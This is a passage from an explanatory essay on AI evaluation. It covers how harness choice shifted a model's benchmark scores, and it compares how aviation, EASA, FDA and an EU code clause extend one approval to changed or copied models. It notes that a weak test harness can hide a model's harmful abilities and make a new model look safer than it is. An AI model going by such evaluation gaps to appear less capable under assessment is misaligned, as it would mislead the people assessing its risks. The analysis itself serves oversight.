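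ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. These preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
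|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%. The model did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort, so the harness mattered more in this test than the amount of reasoning.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparisons between the two models were misleading when they mixed harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

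Both of Astra's scores are valid. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with its own company's tools. But a description such as "GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%" leaves out the harness, which changed the result by 37 percentage points. The same omission could be dangerous in a test of harmful abilities, because a model that fails to carry out an attack in an assessor's basic harness might succeed with a customer's better software.

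### Approving a design and checking each copy

Regulators in other fields have had to decide what one approval covers. Aviation authorities approve a design separately from the aircraft built to it. A type certificate covers the design, including its drawings, materials, manufacturing processes and operating limits. The manufacturer uses analysis and tests to show that the design meets the safety rules. Under a separate production approval, the manufacturer has to ensure that each aircraft conforms to the design and is in a condition for safe operation.

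Type certification thus corresponds to the entailment step and production approval to the conformity step. The design allows for small differences between copies. If a drawing permits bolts between 9.95 and 10.05 millimetres thick, engineers can calculate whether the thinnest is strong enough, and inspectors can measure the bolts. The calculation covers every bolt within the range because a thicker bolt of the same material is at least as strong.

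A manufacturer that wants to change the design has to show how much the change matters. US rules treat a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or other characteristics that affect airworthiness. All other changes are major and need a fuller review. A manufacturer needs a new type certificate if the change is so extensive that the authority has to reinvestigate almost the whole design.

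These rules are long established, but machine learning complicates them. Developers often train a network on powerful computers, then compress it and convert it to run on a small computer in an aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addressed this in its non-binding guidance for machine learning, whose second edition appeared in March 2024. EASA asks developers to identify each conversion and each relevant difference between the two computers, and to verify that the converted network keeps the properties they established for the trained one. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on a formal proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation.

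Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have been working on a joint standard, ARP6983 or ED-324, for the same problem. It was still a draft in 2025. Engineers in this field talk about preserving the model's semantics, which means the function its description defines.

An implementation could preserve this function exactly, by producing the same result for every input, or approximately, by keeping its results within a stated distance. Approximate preservation is enough if the original guarantee has a margin larger than that distance, as when a proof about one network carries over to a slightly altered copy. The networks that Szász and colleagues built show why developers have to establish the distance instead of assuming it is small.

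### Approving changes in advance

Retraining may improve a medical device that uses machine learning, but the retrained model is no longer the one the regulator examined. Since December 2022, US law has allowed makers to agree on a predetermined change control plan with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

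For example, a plan for software that detects tumours might allow retraining on scans from more hospitals, as long as each new version finds at least 92% of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans. The approval then covers networks that do not exist yet. These networks share the procedure that produces them and the test they must pass. The guarantee is only as strong as that test, so the statistical limits of testing still apply.

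Small changes could also add up. If each version may be one percentage point worse than the one before, ten changes could leave the last version ten points worse than the original. The law limits a related problem when a maker seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one. The maker must use the version of the existing device that predates any changes made under a plan, so an approval cannot pass along a chain of altered versions.

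The EU code's clause on similarly safe models also extends an assessment to models that nobody has assessed in full. It appeared with the rest of the code in July 2025, and it differs from the other schemes in what it requires to stay the same:

| Scheme | What has to stay the same | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft type certificate and production approval | The approved design | Details within the design's tolerances |
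| EASA guidance on machine learning | The properties established for the trained network | The number format, code and hardware, if the developer verifies those properties again |
| FDA change plan | The device's intended use, the permitted kinds of change and the tests | The weights and the device's performance, within the plan |
| EU clause on similarly safe models | The ways in which harm could foreseeably arise, with benchmark scores no higher than the reference model's, apart from a small margin | Anything else, unless the company knows of a difference that could foreseeably raise the risk |

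The test under the aviation rules is whether each copy matches a design, while the test under the EU clause is whether anyone has found a reason to think that one of two different models is more dangerous. In the example of Opus and Sonnet, the company can rely partly on not knowing of a relevant difference, and does not need to show that the models work in the same way. A company that has studied its models less will know of fewer differences.

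The benchmark condition also depends on the harness, the software used for the tests. Astra's scores differed by 37 points between harnesses, which would be far larger than any small margin. A fair comparison therefore has to use harnesses of equal quality for both models, and they should resemble what customers will use. If a company tested the new model with a weaker harness than the reference model, the new model could appear safer because the harness made it perform worse.

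Even if a company met the clause, its servers might not run the version it compared, so an assessor would still need something like aviation's production approval. The company could record the exact weights and software, store answers to a set of prompts, and rerun those prompts on each server. With the repeatable calculations that Thinking Machines developed, a single changed token on the same hardware and software would show that something was different. Identical answers would show a match only on those prompts. Anthropic uses different kinds of chips, and even a faithful copy may round numbers differently across them, so the company would have to decide in advance how large a difference to accept.
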